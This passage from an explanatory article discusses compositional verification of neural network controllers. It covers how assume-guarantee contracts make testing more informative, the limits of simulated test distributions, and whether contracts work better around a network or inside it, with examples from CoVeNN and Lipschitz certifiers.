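This can make the same number of tests much more informative. Suppose both guarantees apply in 80% of situations. If 3,000 random tests of the whole system produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.1% of situations. If we instead run all 3,000 tests in the remaining 20% and find no failure, we can be equally confident that the system fails in less than 0.1% of those situations, which is less than 0.02% of all situations. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees for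 both the braking system and a drone than they got by testing the whole system with the same computing budget.

The guarantee holds only for the mix of situations in the simulation. If heavy rain is more common on real roads, or the simulated images are unrealistic, the true failure rate may be higher.

### Around the network or inside it

In these examples, contracts are easier to use around a network than inside it. Engineers choose which values pass between a controller and a car, and these values have a physical meaning, so the property the controller needs follows from the laws of motion. Hidden neurons have no such meaning, so CoVeNN, the tool from *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, has to search for its contracts.

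But the comparison favours outer contracts, because the car controller has only two inputs. The braking system's contract makes the camera network's output irrelevant in most situations and tests it in the rest. An outer contract can reduce what a network has to satisfy, but someone still has to prove or test the remaining property. If that property is local robustness for images, the difficulties inside the network remain. The Lipschitz certifiers show that inner contracts can also be simple enough for machine-checked proofs, at least when training has kept the product of the layer norms small.
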